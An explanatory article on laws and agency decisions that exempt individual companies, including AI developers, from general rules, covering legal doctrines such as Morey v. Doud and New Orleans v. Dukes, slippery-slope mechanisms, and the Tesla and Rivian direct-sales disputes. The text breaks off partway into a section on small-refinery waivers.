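# Legal exemptions for individual AI developers and the precedents they create

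## What a firm-specific exemption is and how it can spread

A firm-specific exemption is a decision by a legislature or agency to release one named company, or a group defined so that others cannot join it, from a general legal duty. The practice is much older than computing, but developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have become frequent applicants. A lender, makers of driverless cars, medical chatbot companies and the operator of a large data centre have each obtained some version of it, and the largest model developers have asked for more. When a rule fits a new product badly, people disagree about whether officials should exempt one company, change the rule for everyone or leave it alone.

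New York's law on advanced AI contains both a general exemption and a named one. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* puts its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Any smaller developer is exempt from those duties until its revenue passes that threshold. Another section exempts the Empire AI consortium, a state-backed partnership of research institutions that share computing power, from the whole act. An otherwise identical consortium would have to persuade the legislature to add its name. The same section also exempts accredited colleges, but only for academic research, a limit that does not apply to the consortium.

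Empire AI's exemption may matter little because it is a research body, but commercial firms have also received individual treatment. In 2017, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sent a letter to Upstart, an online lender, saying that the bureau's staff had no present intention of recommending action against the company under a fair-lending law. No other lender could rely on that letter.

A law can limit an exemption to a fixed group of companies without naming them. If a statute exempts every company that held a permit on a date before the statute passed, no other company can qualify later. Lawyers call such a group a closed class. A revenue threshold creates an open class, since firms can grow or shrink past it, but a drafter can add conditions until a class that looks open has only one member.

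### The forms of relief

The strongest form of exemption is a special law, a statute that applies to particular persons or firms rather than to everyone in similar circumstances. It binds agencies, courts and private litigants until the legislature repeals it or it expires. A rival that can show an injury may sue, but it needs a constitutional argument, because one ordinary statute can make an exception to another. American courts give legislatures wide discretion in economic matters, although many state constitutions restrict special laws.

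An agency grants a waiver under a statute or rule that lets it set aside a requirement for an applicant, usually on conditions. The agency must keep to the waiver's terms while it lasts, and other agencies' rules still apply. Waivers are the form of exemption most open to challenge. A competitor or member of the public with a concrete injury, or an applicant whom the agency turned down, can ask a court whether the agency stayed within its power and gave adequate reasons.

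A no-action letter gives the company much less. In it, a regulator, or often only its staff, writes that it does not intend to take enforcement action over the conduct described. The rule stays in force, the regulator can usually change its mind, and courts and other agencies don't have to agree with it. Outsiders can seldom get a court to review the letter, because a statement of staff intentions is rarely a final decision, but they may still be able to sue the company if the underlying law allows private lawsuits.

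Utah grants exemptions by contract. In a regulatory mitigation agreement, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily adjusts or suspends specific state rules for one AI product. The agreement binds the company and the state bodies that sign it, and it cannot lift a federal duty. An outsider challenging the agreement would have to show an injury and argue that the office exceeded its statutory powers.

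In non-enforcement, officials leave a rule in force but do not apply it to a particular firm, and they may not put this in writing. Their decision binds nobody, so a later administration can pursue the same conduct until the time limit for bringing a case expires. Outsiders also find it very hard to contest, because the US Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. Objectors mostly have to rely on statutes that let citizens sue a violator directly. A letter therefore gives the company less security and outsiders less chance to object than a waiver does, and non-enforcement gives the least of both.

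A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which selected firms test products under supervision. It is more a setting for relief than a separate form of relief, since the relief may be a waiver, a letter or a contract.

### The case for uniform rules and the case for tailoring

A long-standing argument for general rules is equal treatment. If two companies create the same danger, they should carry the same duty. Otherwise, the one with better access to officials gains an advantage. General rules are also more predictable, which matters to the public as well as to businesses. A patient or a borrower can read a general rule and know what protection to expect, but can't do so when that protection depends on permissions granted to individual companies.

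Justice Robert Jackson, concurring in *Railway Express Agency v. New York* (1949), observed that officials who can impose a burden on only a few targets escape the political anger they would face if they imposed it on everyone. The same reasoning applies to exemptions. A bad rule that binds the largest firms gives them a reason to get it fixed, and they have the lawyers to do it. Once officials exempt those firms, the smaller ones are still bound by the rule and have lost their most effective ally in changing it. If the rule is a good one, the exemption removes the opposition of the firms most able to attack it, but it also leaves what may be the largest source of the danger outside the rule.

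One argument for tailoring is that legislators write rules with existing products in mind. For example, a vehicle standard may require a mirror for the driver to look into. The mirror serves no safety purpose in a driverless car, but a car without one can be kept off the road. Amending the standard may take years. Exempting one manufacturer lets a limited number of cars run in the meantime, and officials can see how they perform before rewriting the rule.

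Naming the beneficiary also keeps out firms that the exemption was never meant for, because a rival cannot qualify by reclassifying itself. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) study "avoision", conduct that complies with the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. One of their historical examples is Japan's killing of about 330 whales a year under the scientific-research exemption in international whaling rules. They expect AI companies to use the European Union's exemptions for research and open-source models in a similar way, though they acknowledge that few cases were on record when they wrote.

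Still, the mirror example shows a fault in the rule rather than any special merit in the manufacturer, since a mirror that is useless in one maker's driverless car is useless in another's too. The argument therefore supports a temporary exemption while officials amend the standard, and it weakens each year they delay. A longer exemption needs a reason specific to the applicant, such as better test results or a smaller fleet.

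Lobbying can weaken general rules too. According to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, the state's frontier AI bill was amended to address its opponents' concerns. The amendments raised the revenue threshold for the bill's heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million and removed a requirement for independent audits. But the higher threshold benefited every company with revenue between those figures, and the change was made in a public text that anyone could read and criticise.

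### The rules from which AI developers might seek relief

Three American states regulate the developers of the most capable models. California acted first, with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York's governor signed an amended RAISE Act in March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026. All three laws define a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large frontier developer as one that also had, with its affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous year. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a model. They must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone, within 15 days in California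 and 72 hours in the other two states. Large developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. In Illinois, the framework requirement starts in 2028, along with a yearly independent audit that the other two states don't require, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeated violations.

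The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers far more companies and sorts their products by risk. It bans some practices, places detailed duties on "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants, and requires the providers of general-purpose models to document them. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, while fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. An amending regulation that postponed some of the act's duties entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The law firm COBALT notes that duties for stand-alone high-risk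 systems now start on 2 December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028, while the act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The postponement is general relief because it gives every provider of a stand-alone high-risk system the same 16 extra months and every provider of AI built into regulated products the same 12.

General statutes can still leave room for individual treatment. California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. Any developer may benefit, but how much depends on what it has negotiated with the federal government. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly went further by letting a developer with a suitable safety protocol satisfy one of the bill's duties through its own agreement with a federal agency. All three enacted laws also contain an equivalence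 clause, which lets any developer meet certain duties by following a designated federal standard.

### How one exemption leads to another

Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave the best-known account of how one legal decision prepares the way for the next. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) uses "slippery slope" broadly, to cover cases in which a person may like decision A, yet A makes it more likely that others will later adopt decision B, which the person opposes. He later serialised the article online, and one instalment, *Slippery Slope June*, points out that A can do this in many different ways, many of which have little to do with reasoning by analogy. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, by Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, cautions that the second step may still be unlikely even though the first makes it more likely.

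Suppose a state agency gives one company, Alder, a waiver of a rule requiring a doctor to check every X-ray that software reads. A rival, Birch, sells similar software and applies for the same waiver. If the agency refuses, Birch can argue in court that it treated like cases differently without a good reason. The agency must then find a real difference between the products, withdraw Alder's waiver, or grant Birch one too, and granting the second waiver is often easiest.

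The wish for equal treatment can have the same effect in a legislature, where Birch has no such legal claim. Volokh explains that this can happen because some people's preferences have more than one peak. Suppose 40% of legislators want no exemptions but dislike favouritism so much that they would rather exempt both companies than Alder alone. Another 35% trust only Alder, so they most want Alder alone exempt, then neither company, then both. The remaining 25% most want both exempt, then Alder alone, then neither. In a first vote, Alder's exemption beats no exemption by 60 to 40. In a second, extending it to Birch wins by 65 to 35. The legislature ends up exempting both companies, although 75% of its members would have preferred to exempt neither.

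Competition also adds to the pressure for more exemptions. Birch pays doctors to check images and Alder does not, so Alder can charge less. Birch could campaign to repeal the rule for everybody, but that would take longer than getting its own exemption and would help its other competitors. A neighbouring state that wants Alder's jobs may offer the company similar terms without waiting for an application.

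A second waiver is easier to write because the paperwork already exists. The first may have taken the agency months of legal analysis and argument over conditions, whereas the second needs a new name and a few edits. Volokh calls this a cost-lowering slope and, in *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk*, advises decision-makers to consider how a proposal would change the costs of later ones. State AI laws show how readily legislators copy legal text. New York and Illinois reused California's definitions of catastrophic risk and of a large frontier developer almost word for word, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a de facto national standard. Copying can also make rules stricter, as when Illinois adopted California's structure but added the kind of audit that California had dropped.

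Workload can also lead an agency to widen an exemption. Volokh argues in *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* that an intermediate position may not last because it is burdensome to administer. An agency that can study one application closely may find forty unmanageable, and a blanket exemption would remove that work. Ending the waivers would too, but it would take them away from companies that already have them.

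An exemption also changes expectations. In *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, Volokh observes that people often infer from a rule's existence that the reasons behind it are sound, and that the reason they perceive is the one that matters. The agency may have exempted Alder because its software did well on one kind of image. If the public remembers only that the state excused an AI company from medical checks, the next applicant starts from a broader principle than the agency ever adopted. Publishing precise reasons reduces this risk, but an agency that silently declines to enforce a rule gives no reasons.

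The last mechanism is money. Volokh argues in *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes* that a first decision may change the political balance that shapes later ones. Alder now earns more because of its waiver and can spend part of the gain on keeping it, as in theories of regulatory capture, where regulated firms steer their regulator. This mechanism pushes less consistently toward spread than the others do. Alder has a strong incentive to make its waiver permanent and wider, but it keeps its advantage only while Birch has no waiver, so the same lobbyists may try to stop the exemption from spreading.

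Class exemptions can also widen. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* (2026) reports that the European amendments of July 2026 extended several measures from small and medium-sized enterprises to a larger category, small mid-cap companies. Firms just above the old size limit could complain of unequal treatment, much as Birch does. However, the Union's stated aim was simpler compliance, and every company of the right size now qualifies.

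### Legal precedent and political precedent

Lawyers use "precedent" narrowly, to mean a higher court's ruling that binds the courts below it when the same point comes up again. Exemptions seldom create this kind of precedent. A legislature that passes a special law for Alder does not have to pass one for Birch, and a regulator that issues a no-action letter to one firm does not have to issue another. Waivers come closer to binding precedent because the agency may have to explain why it treats a similar applicant differently, but a sound explanation is enough to justify the difference. A judgment that upholds an exemption does bind lower courts, and it settles that the government may grant such relief. That makes later grants safer to attempt, but not compulsory.

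Political precedent is the argument that the government has done this before, which every later applicant can make. No court will enforce it, but officials may still find it hard to answer. A clause stating that a waiver sets no precedent addresses only legal precedent, so later applicants can still make the political argument.

Political precedent works through persuasion, so its influence is hard to prove. An exemption cascade is a series of further exemptions partly caused by the first, and timing alone does not establish that cause. One outdated rule may block two products and lead to two independent waivers. Better evidence would be an applicant citing the earlier exemption, an agency reusing its terms, or a rival suing over it.

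A single exemption may be the best outcome, but people who favour it may vote against it because they expect more to follow. In *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage*, Volokh calls this loss the slippery slope inefficiency and sees constitutional limits as one remedy. Legislators can more easily vote for a first exemption if they trust the courts to block later ones.

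## American Express and the law on statutes that favour one company

In the early nineteenth century, the founders of an American corporation, such as a bank or a canal company, ordinarily asked the state legislature to pass a special law that created the company and listed its powers. This law, called a charter, let the investors own property and go to court as a single body. Many charters also gave a company privileges that no partnership could obtain, such as the power to take land or the right to be the only bank in a town.

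Because legislators could refuse to grant a charter, applicants had a reason to pay for one. In 1812, Governor Daniel Tompkins of New York suspended the legislature for about two months because he believed that the promoters of a new bank were bribing its members. The members came back and chartered the bank anyway. Even without bribes, legislators traded votes for charters in their own districts, and party leaders could keep the most valuable charters for their supporters.

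The economic historians Naomi Lamoreaux and John Joseph Wallis argue that most American laws passed before the middle of the nineteenth century were favours to particular people, groups or places (*Economic Crisis, General Laws, and the Mid-Nineteenth-Century Transformation of American Political Economy*, 2021). Politicians used these laws to reward supporters and had little reason to stop. Pressure to change came in the early 1840s, when eight states defaulted on their debts after borrowing heavily to build canals and set up banks. Lamoreaux and Wallis trace the decisive reform to Indiana's constitution of 1851, which banned special laws on a long list of subjects and required a general law wherever one could apply. Most other states later adopted similar clauses.

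General incorporation acts let founders form a corporation without a special charter from the legislature. New York passed one for certain manufacturers in 1811, and Connecticut opened incorporation to almost any lawful business in 1837. Founders file papers and accept the same conditions as everyone else, so legislators can no longer sell them charters.

Legislators soon found ways round the bans. Ohio's constitution of 1851 prohibited special acts conferring corporate powers on cities as well as companies. The legislature responded with "general" laws for cities within a given population range, drawing the ranges so narrowly that several large cities each had a class to themselves. The state's supreme court ended the practice in 1902.

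The federal Constitution contains no general ban on special laws. Evan Zoldan, a law professor, argues in *Reviving Legislative Generality* (2014) that the Constitution's text and the founders' experience of legislatures that singled people out support a principle that laws should be general, and that courts have neglected it. The Supreme Court has not adopted that principle. Companies objecting to a law that favours a rival have therefore relied mainly on the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause, which forbids a state to deny any person the equal protection of its laws. Courts count corporations as persons under the clause, and a challenge on this ground succeeded in 1957.

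### The American Express exemption

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Morey v. Doud* (1957) concerned an Illinois statute on "currency exchanges", which included businesses that sold money orders. The buyer of a money order pays in advance, and the seller promises to pay the same sum to whoever the buyer names. If the seller becomes insolvent before paying, the recipient may not get the money. Illinois therefore required sellers to obtain a licence, post a bond and submit to inspection. It also barred them from operating on the premises of any other business.

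The American Express Company's money orders were exempt from all of this. American Express sold them through local drug and grocery stores, which the act barred ordinary currency exchanges from doing. Its competitors in the case were three partners, Doud, McDonald and Carlson, who traded as Bondified Systems. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, they held the exclusive right to sell "Bondified" money orders in Illinois, directly or through agents. They needed a licence to do so lawfully, and even with one they could not have sold through drug and grocery stores as American Express did.

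The partners and one of their agents won in a federal trial court, and the Supreme Court affirmed by six votes to three. Justice Harold Burton, writing for the majority, did not dispute that American Express was long established and unquestionably solvent. He objected that the legislature had exempted the company by name instead of exempting any company with the qualities that made it safe. American Express would have stayed exempt even if its finances had collapsed, and Bondified would have needed a licence even if it had become just as sound. The exemption was therefore only remotely connected to the act's purpose of protecting buyers year after year, and it gave American Express a commercial advantage that nobody else could earn. Burton relied on these points together with the creation of a closed class, so the decision did not invalidate every law that names a company.

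Justice Hugo Black dissented. He did not think judges should use the Constitution's broad phrases to supervise a state's economic policy, and he would have reserved close review for laws that touch liberties such as speech and religion. Justice Felix Frankfurter, joined by Justice John Marshall Harlan, thought the majority had ignored a real difference between American Express and sellers the state knew much less about. Frankfurter called it "lifeless logic" to ignore practical differences in favour of abstract similarities.

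Frankfurter's point explains why Illinois might have exempted American Express when it passed the act, but not why the exemption should have survived any later change in the company. Illinois could have exempted every seller that kept a stated sum in reserve and passed an annual audit. American Express might have been the only company to qualify at first, but it would have lost the exemption if its reserves had fallen, and Bondified could have earned one.

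The Court held the act invalid as applied to Bondified but left American Express's exemption in place, so Illinois now had two exempt sellers instead of one. The legislature could still have brought both under the act, but until it did, buyers had less protection than before. A rival that sues over unequal treatment usually wants the same exemption for itself, and the customers who might prefer that both companies follow the rule are often not parties to the case.

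### The pushcart case and rational-basis review

The Supreme Court overruled *Morey* 19 years later in a case about pushcart food sellers. In 1972, New Orleans banned them from the French Quarter but exempted anyone who had been selling there for at least eight years before 1 January of that year. Two vendors qualified, one selling hot dogs and the other ice cream. Nancy Dukes had run her hot-dog business for only about two years. A federal appeals court followed *Morey* and ruled for her.

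In *New Orleans v. Dukes* (1976), the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in an unsigned opinion. The justices thought the city could reasonably begin by removing the newer carts, since their owners had depended on the trade for less time. It could also reasonably regard the two older vendors as part of the quarter's charm. The justices acknowledged that this exemption was essentially the same as the one for American Express. But they decided that *Morey*, the only case in half a century to strike down a purely economic regulation on equal-protection grounds alone, had been a mistake.

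A closed class, however, fitted the New Orleans law better than the Illinois one. New Orleans wanted fewer carts, and closing the exemption to new vendors helps because the number of exempt vendors can then only fall. Fixing the list of exempt companies does nothing to keep them solvent, which was Illinois's aim. A closed class therefore suits a rule that limits numbers better than one that controls a continuing danger, such as a safety rule. After *Dukes*, though, courts do not require a close fit in either case.

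American courts apply rational-basis review, the most lenient test in American constitutional law, to statutes that favour one company. A challenger must first show that the law treats it differently from others in a similar position. Unless the law burdens a fundamental right or uses a suspect category such as race, judges must then uphold it if any conceivable facts would make the distinction rational. Judge Patrick Higginbotham (2026) restated the test for a federal appeals court in *Lucid Group USA, Incorporated versus Monique Johnston*, a dispute over car sales. The government need not produce evidence, while the challenger has to disprove every conceivable justification, including ones no legislator mentioned. A law can also survive review even if it covers too many people or too few.

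American Express's exemption would probably pass this test today. A legislator could have supposed that the company's record made a licence unnecessary and that the state should start by licensing less familiar sellers. New York's exemption for the Empire AI consortium would probably pass as well, since a legislator could suppose that a state-backed research partnership is less dangerous than a commercial developer, and a judge would not need evidence that this is true.

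### Claims still open to a rival

A person or company that officials single out can sometimes sue under the Equal Protection Clause. *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000) began when Grace Olech, an Illinois homeowner, asked her village to connect her house to the water supply. The village demanded a 33-foot-wide strip across her land, but had asked other owners for only 15 feet. Olech believed that officials were punishing her for an earlier lawsuit. The Supreme Court allowed her claim to proceed and confirmed that one person can form a "class of one". She had to show that officials had intentionally treated her differently from similar owners and had no rational basis for doing so.

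Justice Stephen Breyer agreed with the result but worried that every disappointed applicant for a zoning permit would now have a constitutional case. Olech's allegation of ill will eased that worry, because most applicants could not make the same allegation. The other justices did not rely on the allegation.

*Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008) dealt with part of Breyer's concern. Anup Engquist, a public employee, had won damages from a jury after arguing that her superiors had removed her for arbitrary and malicious reasons. The Supreme Court held that public employees cannot bring class-of-one claims. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that some decisions depend on so many individual judgements that unequal results are unavoidable. He gave the example of a driver stopped for speeding, who cannot complain merely because the police officer did not stop others who were also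 speeding.

Lower courts have disagreed about how far this reasoning extends beyond employment. If they apply it to waivers, a software company denied one will find it hard to rely on a competitor's success, because officials can say that each application called for its own judgement. The company may do better under the separate law requiring agencies to give reasons. *Engquist* is less of an obstacle if a legislature writes the exemption into a statute, because no official exercises discretion, but the company still has to overcome rational-basis review.

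State constitutions can offer a stronger claim. The Illinois constitution of 1970 forbids special laws whenever a general law "is or can be made applicable", and it leaves the courts to decide when that is so. In *Best v. Taylor Machine Works* (1997), the Illinois Supreme Court used the clause to strike down a statute that capped damages for pain and similar losses at $500,000 in injury lawsuits. The court pointed out that people with lesser injuries would still receive full compensation, while those with the worst injuries would receive less. The cap therefore benefited the defendants who had done the most harm, and the judges could not connect that result to the legislature's stated aims.

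*Best* involved a broad group of defendants, and the same court was more lenient when a law helped just one company. A 1999 gambling statute let a riverboat casino move to a new town if it held a licence but had not been operating on 1 January 1998. Only Emerald Casino met those conditions, and no other casino could later qualify. A taxpayer sued, but in *Crusius v. Illinois Gaming Board* (2005) the court upheld the law because legislators could rationally have thought that putting an idle licence back into use would bring in revenue and help the local economy. Emerald never opened at the new site because the state's gaming board revoked its licence for other reasons.

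The text of the Illinois clause is stricter than anything in the federal Constitution, but the judges in both *Best* and *Crusius* used a test much like rational-basis review. They applied it more carefully in *Best*, where they compared the law's real effects with its stated aims, than in *Crusius*, where they accepted a plausible economic purpose as enough. A company excluded from an exemption in Illinois therefore has a real argument but cannot count on winning.

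The other two states that regulate frontier developers have similar clauses. California's constitution makes a special statute invalid if a general one can be made applicable. New York's forbids private bills that grant a private corporation an exclusive privilege or immunity. If the legislature in any of the three states exempted one named developer from its AI law, the exemption could be challenged under these provisions. They do not bind Congress, so if a federal statute replaced the states' rules and exempted one company, its competitors could challenge the exemption only under the weaker federal tests.

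### Laws that punish one party or decide one case

The federal Constitution directly bans one type of special law, the bill of attainder, which declares an identifiable person guilty and punishes that person without a trial. The ban binds both Congress and the states, and it can protect companies too. After a radioactive leak at the Indian Point nuclear plant in 2000, New York's legislature barred the plant's owner, Consolidated Edison, from passing the costs of the resulting shutdown on to its customers. A federal appeals court struck that law down in 2002 because the legislature had found one company at fault and punished it.

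However, a law can single someone out and still be constitutional. In *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), former President Richard Nixon challenged a statute that put his papers and tape recordings in government custody. The Supreme Court upheld it. Although the law named Nixon, its purpose was to preserve the records, and the justices called him "a legitimate class of one".

A favour is even further from an attainder, because it punishes nobody. When a state exempts American Express, Bondified's duties stay the same. Bondified may lose customers to a competitor with lower costs, but courts do not regard that loss as a penalty. It would have a stronger attainder claim if the state had removed an exemption from it alone and announced that it deserved this for past misconduct.

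Separation of powers, the principle that legislatures make laws and courts decide cases, sets another limit. In *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that ordered federal courts to reopen securities-fraud cases they had dismissed as too late, holding that Congress cannot undo final judgments. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion rejected the idea that the statute would have been worse had it affected only one case. He wrote that a law imposing a duty or liability on a single person or firm is not invalid for that reason, and he cited the attainder cases as proof. Courts in those cases asked whether the law was also a punishment, which they would not have needed to do if targeting one party were enough to make a law void.

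In 2012, Congress passed a statute to help more than a thousand victims of terrorism and their relatives collect on court judgments against Iran. The statute made available to them about $1.75 billion in assets linked to Iran's central bank, Bank Markazi, and identified those assets by the docket number of the lawsuit. The bank argued that Congress had told the judge who should win. The Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to two in *Bank Markazi v. Peterson* (2016). Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that Congress had changed the law and left the court to apply it, and that Congress may do this for a single pending case.

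Roberts, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, replied in dissent that the statute left the judge nothing of substance to decide. Zoldan also criticised the ruling for giving too little weight to generality. Timing matters for a company seeking relief, because a legislature can usually change the rule that governs a lawsuit against one company while the case is in progress. Under *Plaut*, however, Congress cannot order a court to reopen a final judgment for damages.

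### Tesla's exemption and Rivian's challenge

Car sales show how these doctrines work when a legislature favours the first company to arrive. Many American states forbid manufacturers to sell new cars directly to the public and reserve those sales for independent dealers. According to Higginbotham, such laws date from the 1930s, when General Motors, Ford and Chrysler forced dealers to buy cars they could not sell and ended their contracts at will. A manufacturer could also let its dealers pay to promote a brand, then open its own shop nearby and undercut them. Electric-car makers such as Tesla, Rivian and Lucid have no independent dealers to protect, but most states still block or limit their direct sales, according to the law firm BFKN's *Recent Georgia Supreme Court Decision Represents Latest Authority*.

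Ohio exempted only Tesla from its ban on manufacturers holding dealers' licences. Rivian (2025) gave its account of the law's history in a federal lawsuit filed in August. The state licensed Tesla as a dealer in about 2013, and Tesla opened two stores. The Ohio Automobile Dealers Association sued to have the licences withdrawn, lost, and then lobbied the legislature, which in 2014 prohibited manufacturers from holding dealers' licences. The statute exempts any manufacturer that was selling cars at an established place of business in Ohio on 1 January 2014 and allows it to own up to three dealerships.

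The exception does not name Tesla, but the legislature's research staff wrote that the bill let Tesla keep its two dealerships and open a third while preventing any other manufacturer from getting a licence. Rivian released its first vehicles in 2021, so it could not qualify. It may repair and finance cars in Ohio and deliver cars sold elsewhere, but it may not complete a sale in the state.

The reasoning in *Dukes* covers two of the three stores in this exception. Tesla had invested in those two under the old rules, and a state can reasonably protect a business that relied on those rules. The reasoning does not cover the third store, which did not exist when the law passed. Rivian makes this point in its complaint to show that the exception did more than protect existing operations. InsideEVs' *Rivian Has Had It With Ohio's Approach To Direct Sales* describes the arrangement as a deal between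 the state and Tesla. A deal may explain the number three, and under rational-basis review a court could accept the number as a compromise without requiring a stronger justification.

Rivian asks the court to let it sell cars in Ohio on terms similar to Tesla's. Its complaint cites Tesla's exception as evidence that Ohio sees no real danger in direct sales, but it expressly declines to call the exception unconstitutional and does not ask the court to close Tesla's stores. Rivian argues that the ban on direct sales harms buyers too, and cites a Justice Department estimate that requiring sales through dealers added an average of $2,225 to the price of a car in 2000. As in *Morey*, a victory for the challenger would widen the exemption. Here that might well be good for consumers, because the ban appears to do little for their safety.

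No ruling on Rivian's claims appears to have been reported by early December 2026. The most recent federal decision on the subject came in September 2026, when a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected a challenge to the Texas ban by Lucid, another newcomer, in the opinion by Higginbotham. Lucid wanted the court to compare it with independent dealers, or with manufacturers that have dealers of their own. The panel held that the relevant class was all vehicle manufacturers, and Texas barred all of them. It added that the state could rationally fear the power of a company that both makes and sells cars.

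Two of the three judges, including Higginbotham himself, expressed doubts but agreed because earlier decisions bound them. In a separate opinion, Higginbotham wrote that the Texas ban had no rational purpose when applied to a company without franchised dealers, and that protecting dealers from competition was not a legitimate aim. He also argued that Lucid's model could lower prices, since a manufacturer and a separate dealer each add a markup. Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod had similar doubts and thought the court's broad approval of such bans was in tension with its other decisions on economic protectionism.

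The Texas decision does not bind a court in Ohio, and the facts differ significantly. Texas could argue that it treated all manufacturers alike, whereas Ohio lets one manufacturer sell directly and forbids the rest from doing so. That makes it harder for Ohio to argue that direct sales are harmful in themselves. Ohio could respond that three stores pose little risk and that a legislature may address only part of a problem.

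The Sixth Circuit, whose rulings bind the Ohio court, has issued decisions that help each side. In *Craigmiles v. Giles* (2002), it struck down a Tennessee law that allowed only licensed funeral directors to sell coffins, because shielding a group of businesses from competition was not a legitimate purpose. Two years later, the Tenth Circuit upheld a nearly identical Oklahoma law. The Sixth Circuit was more deferential in *Tiwari v. Friedlander* (2022), upholding a Kentucky rule that made new home-health companies prove that patients needed them. If Rivian wins, it will probably be because the judges look for a real benefit to the public, as the court did in *Craigmiles*, and not because Ohio created a closed class.

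Rivian's complaint relies only on the federal Constitution. Ohio also bans special acts conferring corporate powers, but the Supreme Court held in *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1984) that federal courts cannot order state officials to obey state law. A company that wants to use a special-law clause against a state agency therefore normally has to sue in state court. State courts can be more receptive to newcomers. BFKN reports that in February 2026 the Georgia Supreme Court reversed a trial judge and allowed Lucid to proceed with a challenge to the state's direct-sales ban.

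In Washington State, Rivian and Lucid got relief from the legislature instead. The state had exempted Tesla in 2014, and dealers repeatedly lobbied against exempting other carmakers, according to GeekWire's *The Tesla exemption no more*. Dealers' groups argue that independent dealerships support local investment, repairs and competition between shops selling the same brand. Spokane Public Radio's *Tesla loses Washington loophole as Rivian, Lucid score direct deals* (2026) says the law eventually changed because Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, became unpopular with liberal car buyers and because Rivian threatened a ballot measure.

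That measure would have opened direct sales more broadly. In KUOW's *Tesla loses Washington loophole as Rivian, Lucid score direct deals*, the state senator who sponsored the bill, Marko Liias, said the dealers' main fear was that the manufacturers they already worked with would start selling directly and undercut them. The dealers therefore accepted a compromise that let Rivian and Lucid sell directly but not their existing manufacturers. The governor signed it on 24 March 2026, according to Washington Senate Democrats' *Liias bill expanding direct electric vehicle sales in Washington signed into law* (2026), which cites an estimate that direct sales could raise electric-vehicle adoption by as much as 13% by 2030.

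The new law created another closed class. Sidley's *Washington State Allows Direct Sales of Electric Vehicles* lists the conditions. A manufacturer must be incorporated in the United States, make only electric vehicles and never have signed a franchise agreement with a dealer. It must also have had a service facility in Washington by 1 January 2026 and at least 300 vehicles registered there before that date. Liias told KUOW that only Tesla, Rivian and Lucid qualified.

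Washington's statute answers one of Burton's objections to the American Express exemption. The state may revoke the licence of a manufacturer that no longer meets the conditions, so a company that starts signing up franchised dealers can lose its privilege. His other objection still applies, because a new competitor cannot earn the same treatment. The competitor might have a claim under Washington's constitution, which forbids giving any corporation privileges that are not available on the same terms to all corporations. The state's courts sometimes require actual grounds for such a privilege, whereas a federal court would accept any it could imagine.

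The events in Washington are also reasonably good evidence of an exemption cascade. Rivian and Lucid were competing with a company that already had the right they wanted, and the legislature extended it to them. But the extension took 12 years and depended on a ballot threat and a change in Musk's reputation, so Tesla's exemption was only one of the causes. The dealers accepted two more exemptions to avoid a general rule, which would have hurt them most.

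Colorado, by contrast, lets a manufacturer own a dealership if it makes only electric vehicles and has no franchised dealers for the same line of cars, as Higginbotham notes. The exemption depends on how the company does business, not when it entered the market, so a carmaker founded next year can qualify without a law of its own.

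## Two exemptions that multiplied, for small refineries and exchange-traded funds

Legislatures seldom pass more than a handful of special laws on one subject, but an agency that can grant waivers may decide hundreds of applications, as two American agencies have. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has repeatedly excused small oil refineries from a biofuel requirement. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets, issued more than 300 waivers for exchange-traded funds from 1992 onwards. In 2019 it replaced most of them with a rule that any ordinary exchange-traded fund can use. The EPA still decides refinery petitions one by one, and the losing parties regularly sue it.

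### The hardship test for small refineries

Congress created the Renewable Fuel Standard in 2005 and expanded it in 2007. The standard requires companies that refine or import gasoline and diesel to supply a set amount of renewable fuel, such as corn ethanol, each year. A company can blend the fuel itself or buy credits from someone who has. Each credit, called a renewable identification number (RIN), represents about one gallon of ethanol and expires after two years.

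Congress feared that the standard would hurt small refineries, which it defined as those processing an average of no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day. The limit applies to the refinery, not its owner. EPA's *August 31, 2026 Decisions on Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026) points out that large multinational companies own many small refineries. All small refineries were exempt until 2011. After that, a refinery could petition EPA "at any time" to extend its exemption because of "disproportionate economic hardship".

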